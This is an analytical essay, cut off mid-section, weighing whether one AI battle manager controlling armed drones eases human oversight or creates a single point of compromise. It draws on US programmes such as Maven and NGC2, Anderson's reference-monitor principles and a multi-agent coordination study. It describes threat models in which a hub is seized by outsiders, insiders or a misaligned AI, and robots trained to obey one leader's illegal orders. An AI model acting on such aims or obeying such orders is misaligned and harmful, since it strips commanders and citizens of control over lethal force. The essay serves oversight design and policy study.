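# Centralized AI battle managers: easier human oversight or a single point of compromise

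## What an AI battle manager is and how forces can be connected to one

Battle management is the part of military command that turns information about a fight into tasks for particular weapons. Staff officers long did this with maps, radios and telephones, but armed forces increasingly use software, some of which relies on machine learning. The people or software that do this work are called a battle manager. They build a picture of the fight, match weapons to targets and issue tasks to platforms, which are vehicles, drones, ships or launchers that carry sensors or weapons. When many platforms get their tasks through a single battle manager, that battle manager is a hub.

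Some people think a hub offers the best chance of keeping armed machines under human control, since a commander can watch, audit and switch off one system more easily than a thousand. Others point out that an enemy, a disloyal insider, a supplier or the AI itself could control the whole force by taking over that one system. Another proposal divides command into layers so that no layer can start an attack alone. Much of the disagreement depends on which parts of the work the hub does, and the American systems closest to being hubs do less of it than the phrase "AI battle manager" suggests.

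### From sensor to strike

Battle management has roughly seven steps. Sensors watch an area (sense). The battle manager combines their reports into one picture, for example by working out whether a radar return and a drone's video show the same vehicle (fuse). It orders possible targets by importance (rank) and finds each one a weapon that can reach and destroy it (match). A person or a rule permits the attack (authorize). The weapon fires (strike), and the battle manager stores what it proposed, who approved it and what the weapon hit (record). Soldiers call the sequence from sensing to strike a kill chain.

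Software already does much of this. In November 2025 the US Army's 4th Infantry Division fired artillery at Fort Carson, Colorado, in an exercise named Ivy Sting 2. In a press call from the exercise, transcribed in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, described how a mission ran. An observer on a hill and a drone overhead watched an impact area that held old vehicles. The drone's video was uploaded to the cloud, and the soldiers working with the recognition model downloaded it for the model to search. The team had spent a week training the model to treat the old vehicles as tanks. When the model labelled one a tank, the label generated the fire mission, a request for artillery fire on it. The drone also assessed the damage. Ellis said that the model had only one target to find, that the soldiers knew roughly where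 it was, and that he had no figure for how much time the software saved.

Matching weapons to targets is the step where a computer has the clearest edge, because so much of it is arithmetic. A common way to score an allocation is to multiply each target's value by the chance of destroying it and add up the results. If n drones attack the same target and each has a chance p of destroying it, the combined chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose, with invented figures, that two drones face two targets worth 10 points and 6 points, and p is 0.8. If each drone picks the more valuable target without regard to the other, they destroy it with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, for an expected score of 9.6. If a battle manager sends one drone to each target, the expected score is 8 + 4.8 = 12.8. Real allocations also have to account for range, fuel, ammunition and the position of friendly troops, but the gain still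 comes from comparing the pairings before anybody shoots.

A decision-support system recommends a target or an action for a person to approve. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that recommend from those that only describe, such as software that merges sensor streams into a common picture, though they acknowledge that the picture also influences what a commander decides. The Pentagon's 2023 directive, which the paper quotes, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

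### JADC2, Maven and NGC2

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's concept for linking the sensors of all the services into one network that AI helps to run. The programmes under it include the Army's Project Convergence, which is a series of experiments, the Navy's Project Overmatch, and the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System. The early work was basic. In 2020 the Army and the Air Force agreed to spend two years on common standards for passing data between them. The authority to approve a strike stays with the commanders whose forces carry it out, and JADC2 has no console of its own for giving that approval.

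Maven Smart System is the closest thing to an AI battle manager in daily use. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, and its main software contractor is the data-analysis company Palantir. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), a trade-press item about the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes a single interface that merges sensor and intelligence feeds and lets users identify targets, weigh possible responses and track the outcome. By that description, Maven has a part in every step except authorizing and carrying out the strike. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, an increase a Pentagon official linked to the war with Iran. A March 2026 memo directed the department to make Maven a formal acquisition program, known as a program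 of record, by the end of the fiscal year.

The public evidence on who approves a strike when Maven is used consists mostly of statements by the people who use it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), a second-hand account that draws on American reporting, relays a Washington Post report that Maven generated and prioritized targets in the Iran campaign. It also relays a statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

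Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the U.S. Army's replacement for the older systems that help run its artillery, logistics and airspace. The Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) describes four layers: transport, which moves the data; infrastructure, which consists of the computers; the data; and the applications soldiers use. Two divisions tested separate versions. The Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) describes its June 2026 decision to use one data layer for both. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, leads the work. Its Lattice software and Palantir's Foundry carry data between the front line and the cloud, while Raft, a smaller firm, supplies the registries of available data and the tools that convert data between formats.

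The Army is now expanding this data layer quickly. A September contract worth $162.8 million, with options up to $1.8 billion over five years, will take it to I Corps, which commands soldiers across the Indo-Pacific (Military Times, *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system*, 2026). Nine firms will write applications that run on it, for functions ranging from intelligence and artillery to supply (Military Times, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026). I Corps wants the system throughout its formation by the end of fiscal 2027, but its commander told reporters that this depends on funding (Ceder, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, 2026).

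A data layer that every application shares is not a hub, because it assigns no tasks. Many commands still depend on it at once, which is why an internal Army memo from 2025 criticizing the security of an early NGC2 prototype drew attention. The Army uses the word "hub" more narrowly. At Ivy Mass, a division-wide exercise in May 2026, Ellis's armoured vehicle served as the main "hub", according to *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026). Its computers kept applications running for other vehicles, the "spokes", when outside links were poor. That arrangement concerns computing power and does not settle who commands whom. The Army also does not plan to fold everything into NGC2. On the 2025 press call, Joseph Welch, the official then leading the effort, said that rapid-fire control systems, where safety comes first, would connect to it through interfaces.

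A reporter on that call asked whether a human still always had eyes on the target before the decision to fire. Ellis said yes, and added that it was early days. He expected the software to sort and prioritize more of the incoming video as the volume grew. Six months later, at Ivy Mass, the division was using NGC2 across two brigades. The sergeant whom Bailey and Walker quote still had a fire support officer, who coordinates a unit's artillery, sending each mission to the guns. Osborn (2026), writing in November for the defence site Warrior, quotes an officer of the same division who says its commanding general now makes decisions on fresher data. Osborn also claims that going from identification to attack now takes "milliseconds", which is hard to reconcile with a person making the decision, and elsewhere in the article he writes "from minutes to seconds". The Washington Times (2025) is more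 precise about a smaller part of the chain. Checks on airspace, nearby soldiers and weapon readiness used to take as long as 20 minutes, and a major in the division said they now took seconds.

A fully automated hub would carry out all seven steps for a whole force with nobody in between. None of these systems is close to that in scope. JADC2 remains several programmes, staffs still have to act on Maven's output, and NGC2 has reached only two divisions and part of a corps. Authorization is closer to being automated, because an officer only has to send on a fire mission that software has generated, and removing the officer would take little engineering. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army 4th Infantry Division tests next-generation command systems* quotes a fire control officer in the division who expected Ivy Mass to let her team test an "autonomous sensor-to-shooter" kill chain. The officer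 remains partly because of doubt about the recognition models, for which the Army has published little data on error rates, and partly because of policy.

Under the 2023 directive, the people who command or operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any decision to use force with it, as Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) notes. That wording does not require a person to approve each shot.

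### Four ways to command many machines

A force can share its data widely and still leave decisions to many people. According to Hepworth and colleagues, a centralized force concentrates decision-making authority in one person or a few, a decentralized force distributes it, and most real forces mix the two. Many Western armies profess mission command, a philosophy with Prussian roots in which a leader states the purpose and limits of an operation and leaves the method to subordinates.

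The same choice arises with groups of robots. In *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2014) argued that swarms of cooperating machines could bring greater mass, coordination and speed to the battlefield. In *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) arranged the ways of commanding them on a scale from centralized to decentralized.

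Under central control, every drone reports to one planner, which assigns each drone its tasks. The planner can quickly find a good allocation, but it needs enough bandwidth to receive every report and send every order, and its detailed plans may fail when the battlefield changes. Under hierarchical control, squad-level controllers direct small sets of drones and higher controllers direct the squads, much as an army organizes its soldiers.

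Coordination by consensus has no controller. The drones exchange messages and agree on a plan by voting or by auction, which can work over low-bandwidth links. In an auction for the two-target case above, the first drone claims the ten-point target. A second drone would add only 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6 expected points by attacking the same target but 4.8 by attacking the other, so it bids for the other. The drones reach the same plan as the hub, but they need some time to exchange messages.

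Emergent coordination doesn't even require messages. Each drone reacts to what its neighbours do, as birds in a flock do, or to traces that others leave in their surroundings, as termites do when they build. Scharre's human example is the airborne landing in Normandy in 1944. The scattered drop wrecked the Allied plan, yet the Germans found it nearly impossible to counter small bands of paratroopers who were following very simple guidance. He acknowledges that commanders may not be able to predict what such a swarm will do.

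One operator flying many drones, or a string of drones following a leader, can look like a swarm from the ground. An essay in War on the Rocks classes both as central control, because the drones cannot adapt together when something unexpected happens. Control models can also be combined. Scharre describes research on strategy games in which separate software agents handled tactics, the movement of squads and the overall plan. He thought the best swarm would switch between control models as its communication links dropped and returned.

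An independent platform chooses its actions within orders written by a person, without a hub assigning each task or target. Swarms that coordinate by consensus or by emergence consist of independent platforms.

### Planner and gate

A hub can perform two different functions, planning and gating. The planner decides what should be done. It takes in the picture of the fight and issues tasks, such as ordering drone 412 to attack a launcher at a given position immediately. The gate takes in the same picture together with a task that something else has proposed, then permits or blocks the task and records it. It cannot issue tasks itself. A software gate might check whether the target lies inside the area that the commander approved, whether it appears on a list of protected sites, and whether the permission to attack is still valid.

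Scharre came close to this distinction when he suggested dividing the human work by function, with one controller setting a swarm's goals and another approving high-risk actions such as the use of force. In the Army's exercises, the recognition model and the artillery software do part of the planner's work, and the officer who sends the mission acts as the gate. The roles are not fully separate, because the same officer can also draw up missions. Having a person act as the gate also does not guarantee a real check, as witnesses stressed to members of Congress in September 2026.

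Someone who takes over a planner can start an attack, while someone who takes over a gate can only let bad proposals through and block good ones until the force is unable to fire. This difference depends on two conditions. The weapon must be unable to release without the gate's permission, because otherwise the gate only keeps a record. The gate must also run outside the planner, because otherwise anyone who corrupts one controls both.

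### A force of a thousand drones

The comparisons here use a hypothetical force of 1,000 armed drones in ten groups of 100. In every case, human commanders give the force its overall orders, but who assigns the targets varies.

| Arrangement | Who tasks a drone | Drones under each controller | Controllers needed to command 600 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hub | The hub | 1,000 | 1 |
| Ten separate group controllers | The controller of its group | 100 | 6 |
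| Independent platforms | The drone itself, within its orders | 1 | 600 |

The last column uses 600 drones as the decisive share, meaning enough of the force to defeat or coerce the rest. Like the other figures, this one is invented. In a real force, the share would depend on where the drones were, what they carried and whether the rest could organize a defence. A small number in the right place might be enough.

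A system is compromised when someone or something not entitled to command it controls or corrupts it, or when someone entitled to command it uses it against its lawful purpose. This covers a foreign intelligence service that breaks into the hub and a general with valid credentials who turns the drones on his own parliament. It also covers a hub whose AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its operators did not intend, even if nobody has broken in.

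The count of six group controllers assumes that an attacker must compromise them one at a time. If all ten run the same software and take updates from the same supplier, one flaw could let an attacker compromise all ten. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or attack disables or corrupts several supposedly separate systems at once. The same risk applies to 1,000 independent drones with identical code.

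An enemy may also cut a controller off from its drones. The drones then follow their lost-link behaviour, which their makers program in advance. They might fly home, circle and wait, land, or carry on with their last task. Drones can also be given an expiring authorization, a permission to use force that lapses after a set time unless someone renews it. Suppose the hub permits all 1,000 drones to attack for thirty minutes and an enemy jams it after ten. The drones can keep attacking for twenty more minutes and must then stop. If the permission never lapsed, they could continue until they ran out of fuel, weapons or targets.

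## The argument that one hub is easier to supervise, audit and stop

People who want armed machines to take their tasks from one hub usually begin with the limits of human attention. The argument runs as follows:

1. People can pay attention to only a few things at once.
2. A hub brings the decisions of a force to one place, where a few people can watch them.
3. Investigators can audit one log of those decisions more easily than a thousand.
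4. Commanders can set the rules of engagement, which state when and against whom a force may fire, in one place and correct them there.
5. One order to the hub can halt every weapon.
6. If fewer people hold the authority to use force, fewer people can misuse it.
7. So people keep better control over a force with one hub than over a force whose platforms decide separately.

Different writers have defended parts of this argument, and some of them would reject its conclusion. Some parts also depend less on a hub than others, because commanders can get some of the same benefits from many separate machines that run the same rules.

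### Seeing the decisions

Supervision is easier when a plan exists before the machines carry it out. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, reviewed the engineering research on human control of swarms when most swarms existed only in simulations and laboratories. She found that engineers can more easily plan a swarm's behaviour in advance if it is centrally controlled. With a decentralized swarm, they can check that every drone meets its specification, but this does not verify how the group will behave. Verbruggen thought researchers might still solve that problem.

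Operators also have to steer a decentralized swarm indirectly, for instance by changing the distance that drones keep from one another, or by taking over one drone and relying on the others to react to it. Repeatedly ordering a half-scattered swarm to join up can scatter it further, so it is sometimes better to wait. A hub avoids much of this because it holds a list of tasks that a person can read and change before the drones receive them.

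The accuracy of that list depends on the reports used to compile it. Verbruggen warned against expecting reliable contact with every drone in a large swarm. She also noted that centrally controlled swarms need a lot of computation, are slow to distribute commands and cope badly with the loss of their leader. A hub could show its staff a seemingly complete map of 1,000 drones on which 200 positions were several minutes old.

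*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) proposes a role for "AI operators" modelled on the mahouts who drove elephants in ancient armies while other soldiers fought from towers on the animals' backs. The operators would leave the fighting to others and look for patterns of behaviour across many weapons, using displays of how the weapons' neural networks were responding. They could swap one model for another or switch it off. If the same anomaly appeared in a large share of the models, the weapons would have to disengage immediately. An operator watching a single weapon cannot tell a local glitch from a fault in the whole force, so this kind of supervision requires combining information from many weapons.

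It does not require a single planner, though. Feldman and colleagues want several models with different designs and a varied group of operators, because if every weapon used the same model, an enemy who found one way to fool it could make them all ineffective. They also expect jamming to cut the operators off at times. Software that had learned by shadowing the operators would then supervise the weapons, and a simpler, rule-based failsafe could withdraw the weapons if they went too long without human supervision.

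### Setting the rules once

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, argues that doctrine and the rules of engagement should settle hard choices before a battle, because a tired soldier with seconds to decide will settle them inconsistently. In his example, soldiers in a combat zone see a white van and know little except that intelligence reports have linked a white van to a threat. If they hold fire they may miss an attack, and if they shoot they may kill civilians. No system can remove both risks, so somebody has to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other. Santoro places control "not at the moment of decision, but at the moment of design". People in the field would watch for drift, such as a pattern of attacks that departs from what the commanders expected, instead of vetoing single strikes.

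Suppose the recognition software scores each van from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to carry fighters, and a commander allows attacks only above 0.9. A hub stores that threshold as one number, which a lawyer can review and the commander can raise to 0.95 for all later tasks after a bad strike. The commander could also load the same threshold into 1,000 independent drones before launch, so consistency doesn't require a hub. The hub's advantage is that it makes the threshold easier to correct. Independent drones that lost contact would keep choosing targets under the old threshold, whereas drones that depended on a hub would receive no new tasks while out of contact.

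Critics object that battles vary too much for rules of this kind. In the Modern War Institute essay, Santoro replies that if a situation is too novel for a model trained on extensive data, a single person under stress is unlikely to do better. That may be true of any one decision, but if the threshold in the hub is wrong, every drone makes the same mistake until somebody notices. Soldiers misjudge vans in different ways, and some of them hold back.

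It also matters who writes a hub's rules. Verbruggen compares two American air-defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and Patriot. Aegis commanders write a doctrine for each new mission that limits what the system may do in particular situations, and a person has to insert a physical key before a missile can fire. Patriot crews choose among modes that the system's makers programmed. According to the account she cites, Aegis is meant to capture the intent of the mission's commander, while Patriot embodies the intent of its designers and testers. If a hub's rules came with the software, its commander would be in the same position as a Patriot crew.

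### One log and one stop order

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, written for the National Defense University in Washington, Annett and Giordano (2025) say an accountable system would need a continuous archive of how it functioned, the sequence of its decisions and what its operators entered. Lawyers could use it to review a strike, and commanders to revise their tactics. A hub makes such an archive easier to keep because all the entries share one clock and one format. The entries also survive when a drone crashes, whereas records on board an independent drone may be destroyed with it.

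A log is a limited safeguard, however. *Protection of Information*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 notes on security principles, lists the analysis of audit logs as a way to detect violations rather than prevent them. If a hub keeps its own log, whoever controls the hub may be able to rewrite it, so a trustworthy copy has to be stored where the hub cannot alter it.

A force that gets all its tasks from one hub is simple to stop in principle, because the hub can stop issuing tasks and cancel the permissions it has already given. Annett and Giordano want cutoffs of this kind that work immediately. By contrast, some researchers Verbruggen cites doubt that people could easily abort the mission of a swarm with emergent coordination once it had begun to act dangerously. But the hub's order still has to reach the drones, and an enemy may be jamming their communications.

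Annett and Giordano disagree with Santoro about the role of human supervisors. They want a human to evaluate and approve each engagement, and they accept the delay, because they think only human reasoning can judge whether an attack is proportionate. A single hub makes this harder because approvals for the whole force would queue in one place. It suits supervisors who watch for patterns much better than those who approve each strike.

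### Fewer people with the authority to use force

If everyone with authority over weapons has some chance of abusing it, a force that gives fewer people that authority should suffer fewer abuses. Governments reason in a similar way when they let very few people order the use of nuclear weapons. Verbruggen worries that a person who uses many networked machines at once may feel less responsible for the outcome. A single named commander at a hub would at least know that an inquiry would question them. But that commander would also be using the most machines, so her worry applies to the hub as well.

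Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 armed drones are controlled either by one hub commander or by ten group controllers with 100 drones each, and that each person has an independent 0.1% chance of misusing their drones in a given year. The chance of any misuse that year is 0.1% with the hub and 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, with the group controllers. The hub makes an incident about ten times rarer, but the incident would involve ten times as many drones, so the expected number of misused drones is one a year in both cases.

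Someone who thinks the harm rises in proportion to the number of drones should therefore be indifferent between the two arrangements. Someone who fears a coup, where 600 drones might succeed and 100 would fail, should prefer ten controllers who are unlikely to conspire. The argument for the hub is stronger if having fewer commanders lets the armed forces choose and watch each one more carefully. If careful vetting cut the yearly chance of misuse by a hub commander to 0.01%, the expected number of misused drones would fall to one over ten years. But a defender of the hub would have to show that the same effort could not make ten controllers just as reliable.

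It is also easy to miscount the people who can control a hub. Its commander has formal authority, but the administrators who maintain it and the engineers who write its software may be able to control it too. The U.S. Air Force faced this problem in 1972, when Anderson noted in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that people outside the Air Force's control had written the operating systems its computers depended on, and that somebody might have left a hidden entrance, or trapdoor, in one of them.

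### The reference monitor

James Anderson was a consultant who wrote that report for a panel of computer-security specialists. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel had to work out how to keep a hostile user from taking it over. The design it recommended relies on a reference monitor, which is a checkpoint between the users' programs and everything they might want to reach. When a program asks to open a file, the monitor looks up whether that user may open it, allows or refuses the request, and records the attempt. The monitor has to meet three conditions:

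- It must be always invoked, so that no request can go around it.
- It must be tamper-proof, so that nobody without authority can alter it or its list of permissions.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The case for a hub can be made precise by treating the hub as a reference monitor. In a force of drones, the hub would check each proposal to attack against the rules of engagement and record it in a log. If a hub met all three conditions for a reference monitor, its supervisors could rely on it. But a hub can meet some of the conditions and fail others, and a planner and a gate do not meet them equally well.

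A hub is always invoked only if no weapon can fire without it. The key in the Aegis system is a physical version of this condition. A drone that chooses its own targets when its link drops fails the condition, because an enemy can then remove the hub's check by jamming the link. Expiring authorizations also loosen it, because the drone may fire several times on one check before the authorization lapses. Shorter authorizations come closer to meeting the condition, but they make the drone more dependent on its link. A hub also has to cover every weapon, and a check inside NGC2 would not by itself stop the rapid-fire systems that the Army plans to keep outside it.

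Tampering is a harder problem for a hub than for a locked cabinet. Anderson (1972) observed in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that shared computers had replaced manual controls, which people could easily see, with intangible controls inside programs. An attacker can change a permission in a hub without leaving visible damage such as a broken lock. A hub also takes in sensor feeds, messages and software updates from many places, and any of them might let an attacker in. Running the gate on a separate computer that accepts only a few kinds of message would remove most of these routes.

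An enemy can also change what an AI planner proposes without touching its code. Feldman and colleagues raise this worry when they describe enemies who learn how to fool a model. A gate can be fooled in a narrower way. If the reported position of a target is false, the gate can apply its rules correctly and still approve an attack on the wrong place.

The greatest difference concerns size. A gate's checks on the approved area A, the protected sites P and the expiry time T fit on one line, for an attack at position x and time t:

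allow(x, t) = (x ∈ A) and (x ∉ P) and (t < T)

Programmers could write this in a modest amount of ordinary code. Testers could check cases at the edges of each area, and mathematicians could try to prove that the program follows the formula. A planner built on a large neural network, however, may contain billions of learned numbers, and nobody can work out from them everything it would propose.

Testing the planner's behaviour does not close this gap. In Anderson's day the armed forces hired "tiger teams" to break into their own systems, and every team he knew of had succeeded. Anderson pointed out that even a failed attempt would not have shown that a system was secure, because the team might have missed something. Likewise, a hundred exercises in which the planner behaves well would not show that it is secure. Anderson also thought there was little chance of securing a system later if its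 designers had not built security in from the start. One of his examples was the operating system behind the Pentagon's worldwide command and control network.

A hub also fits poorly with another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, listed in the notes to *Protection of Information* as "least common mechanism": users should share as little machinery as possible. A planner for a whole force makes them share far more than a gate does.

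Because the gate is small, it can check very little. Its formula can establish that a position lies outside the listed hospitals, but not whether the people there are trying to surrender. If the designers add a recognition model to judge that, they bring back the learned numbers that nobody can verify. A commander can probably have a verified check on where and when a force attacks, but the judgement about whom it attacks will have to come from people or unverified software.

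### What the multi-agent study measured

Some experimental evidence exists on whether a coordinator catches the mistakes of those it coordinates, although it comes from software tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, reports tests of AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a task in several steps. The six sets of tasks included financial analysis, web research, repairing software and crafting objects in Minecraft. The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement with the same prompts, tools and computing budget.

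One study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and the system combined their answers without comparing them. In a centralized team, one agent divided up the work and checked the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debated one another. A hybrid team had a coordinator, and its members also sent some messages directly to each other.

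| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Error amplification in working records | Extra turns compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | none |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 17.2 | 58% |
| Centralized team | 46.3% | 4.4 | 285% |
| Decentralized team | 47.7% | 7.8 | 263% |
| Hybrid team | 45.2% | 5.1 | 515% |

Kim and colleagues estimated the 17.2 and the 4.4 from the text that the agents produced while working, as a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures. They put the ratio of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams could not have failed 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agents failed about 53% of their tasks, so a team that failed every task would have failed less than twice as often.

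The task completion results also favor a hub less. Centralized teams did much better than independent ones but no better than a single agent, and they took nearly four times as many turns. Decentralized teams, which had no coordinator, completed slightly more tasks than centralized ones. The study is therefore decent evidence for having agents check one another's work, but poor evidence for having one agent do all the checking.

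The benefit also depended on the task. Centralized teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, but 50.3% lower in Minecraft crafting, where each step depends on the one before. A battle probably contains both kinds of work. The result that best fits the case for a battle manager is that agents in centralized teams lost track of facts they needed in only 8.3% of cases, against 11.2% in decentralized teams and 24.1% in independent ones.

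*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) formally explains why a coordinator helps. Suppose that n agents each make an error independently with probability p, and that one uncaught error spoils the result. Without a check, the chance of failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a coordinator catches a share d of the errors, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ. In an invented example with ten agents, a 2% error rate and a coordinator that catches three in four errors, the chance of failure falls from 18.3% to 4.9%.

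Armed drones would violate the assumptions behind that result. If they all ran the same recognition model, one good decoy could fool many of them, and a coordinator that used the same model would probably miss it too. The coordinator might also catch a smaller share of errors when an enemy flooded it with targets. The result also assumes that the coordinator only removes errors, whereas a planner can add its own.

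The experiment is weak evidence about weapons for similar reasons. Its teams had at most nine agents, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test long-running tasks, real-world feedback or tasks that involve operating a physical machine. They also found that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks alone, so models stronger than those they tested, the newest of which date from 2025, may gain less from a coordinator. No person supervised the coordinator, so the study cannot show whether a human would have noticed its mistakes. Nor did anyone try to take it over. All the agents were working towards the same goal, and how well an honest coordinator checks its team does not show what a hostile one could make the team do.

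## The argument that whoever controls the hub controls the force

Critics of the hub worry most about a hostile coordinator. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) argues that an army becomes easier to turn against its own country as software replaces the people who pass its orders down. The article was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for rapid progress in AI. He expects armies to automate anyway, and much of the article adapts safeguards used to control nuclear weapons.

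### Obedience with room to refuse

Torges describes an army as a network of nodes. Each node is a person or machine that receives orders and carries them out or breaks them into smaller ones. For example, a general orders a force to take and hold an island, staff officers turn this into orders for ships and landing craft, and eventually somebody receives an order to fire at a particular target. Whoever commands the general's staff therefore commands the guns, as long as each level faithfully carries out or passes on its orders.

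Each level also has a little room to resist orders. A lieutenant may question an order that doesn't fit what the unit can see, a colonel may carry out a reckless order slowly, and any soldier may refuse one that is manifestly unlawful. An army could not function if people did this often, but in the rare case when someone corrupt or mistaken gives the order, the people below can keep it from being carried out.

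Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, used this latitude in 1983, when a warning system reported that the United States had fired five nuclear missiles. Protocol required him to tell his superiors. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Scharre, thinks that doing so would almost certainly have triggered a retaliatory strike. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not pass the alarm on. He broke a procedure rather than refusing to fire. The warning had to pass through him alone, so a chokepoint can protect a country if the person there is willing to refuse.

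A hypothetical example shows how much refusal can matter. Ten commanders each control 100 drones, and a plotter needs 600 to overthrow the government. If each commander independently has a 50% chance of going along, the plotter gets at least six of them about 38% of the time. If the chance is 30%, the plotter succeeds less than 5% of the time. Software that carries out every order with valid credentials would give a plotter who had those credentials all 1,000 drones. However, real officers would watch one another rather than decide independently, and a careful plotter would replace the doubtful ones beforehand, so human refusal may protect a country less than these figures suggest.

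### When software passes on the orders

Software has begun to replace the people at the bottom of the chain of command. Torges gives the example of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside a crewed aircraft and take direction from it. They replace human wingmen, who could have questioned the pilot. The next step is a "mothership", a lead drone that receives an objective, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and works out the attacks for the other drones. Torges sees nothing in principle to stop software from taking over each higher level until one person gives orders and machines do everything else. A corrupted order would then reach every weapon with no one in between to question it.

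Torges thinks the machines could still work out for themselves how to achieve an objective, as mission command requires of human subordinates, but lack the independence to question it.

The danger rises well before all the officers are gone. According to Torges, it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force, where a node has control only if no other node can refuse its orders. For example, suppose 1,000 drones are split into ten equal groups and an attacker wants 600 of them. If each group's controller can refuse orders from above, the attacker must compromise six controllers. If all ten controllers are programs that carry out whatever a headquarters sends them, the attacker needs to compromise only the headquarters.

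A hub is therefore only part of the problem. A thousand drones that pick their own routes and targets still have one controller in Torges's sense if they all accept orders from the same minister. A government could also create the risk without replacing its soldiers, by adding an autonomous branch strong enough to coerce the human army.

Torges argues that redundant paths keep a force available when an enemy destroys parts of it, but do nothing to stop someone who controls the command system from directing the whole force. In his view, supporters of networks like JADC2 would be confusing these two properties if they replied that integration removes single points of failure. He quotes a description of the programme as a "disaggregated, distributed, resilient kill web", with so many redundant paths that no broken link can stop it.

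Adding copies of a hub can make control of the force less secure. Suppose, with invented figures, that an enemy has a 20% chance of destroying each copy and a 2% chance of compromising it. Assume also that these chances are independent and that every copy can task the whole force. Going from one copy to five cuts the chance that the enemy destroys every copy from 20% to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, but raises the chance that the enemy controls at least one copy from 2% to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.

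Torges thinks armies will concentrate control without deciding to, because each step makes them faster or cheaper. An army may also feel forced to match a rival that automates, and leaders may prefer subordinates who don't argue. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base that illustrates the appeal of automation. An AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97% of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of theirs were rated viable. The test lasted two weeks, a vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, and an operator said experienced planners still had to finish the work.

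The essay recommends shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information while largely keeping the part that coordinates that information and is accountable for it. It also warns that a headquarters that loses too much expertise may become a single point of failure. Torges's argument implies another drawback, because each planner who leaves is one fewer person who might object to an order.

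Armed services also resist automation that threatens their careers and self-image. Torges recalls that the Air Force was slow to adopt drones until wartime demand forced it to, which Robert Gates, then the defence secretary, likened to "pulling teeth". Torges believes such resistance will delay automation but eventually give way. He says the catastrophic version of the problem is not imminent, because systems capable of running a whole force are years away.

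### An attacker from outside

Drones accept tasks from the central planner, so a foreign attacker who takes it over can command them without forging orders. Ten minutes of control might be enough to send several hundred drones against their own side's airfields. An attacker who compromises one independent drone controls only that drone, and has to start again for the next unless the drones share a weakness.

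Disabling a hub is probably easier than taking control of it, however. A 2026 RAND Europe study for Britain's foreign ministry concluded that the tools for attacking non-nuclear command systems may favour disruption over control. Jamming, cyber-attacks and strikes on key nodes are relatively accessible, and the victim may struggle to prove who was responsible. An enemy who only wants to win a battle may be content to disable the hub.

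RAND Europe also found that greater connectivity gives attackers more ways in. Command systems now rely on commercial cloud services, satellites and undersea cables that armed forces do not control. A planner needs far more of these connections than a gate does.

AI may also make hacking easier. A 2026 forum post, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, singles out the hacking of autonomous military systems as a route to a coup that deserves attention following Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In tests by the research organisation METR, summarized in War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, the model wrote software exploits that would take a well-paid expert a working day but failed a code-breaking challenge. On that evidence, AI would currently do more to help an attacker exploit flaws in the hub's software than break the encryption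 on its orders.

### A coup from inside

An insider could take control of the hub without breaking in. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, points out that even dictators depend on other people, such as soldiers, officials and workers. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a leader could make the systems loyal to one person, meaning they would carry out that person's orders, even illegal ones.

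This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, officials rush to buy robot soldiers because tensions with a rival country are rising. The head of state insists that the robots follow the commander-in-chief's orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear guidance on which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order.

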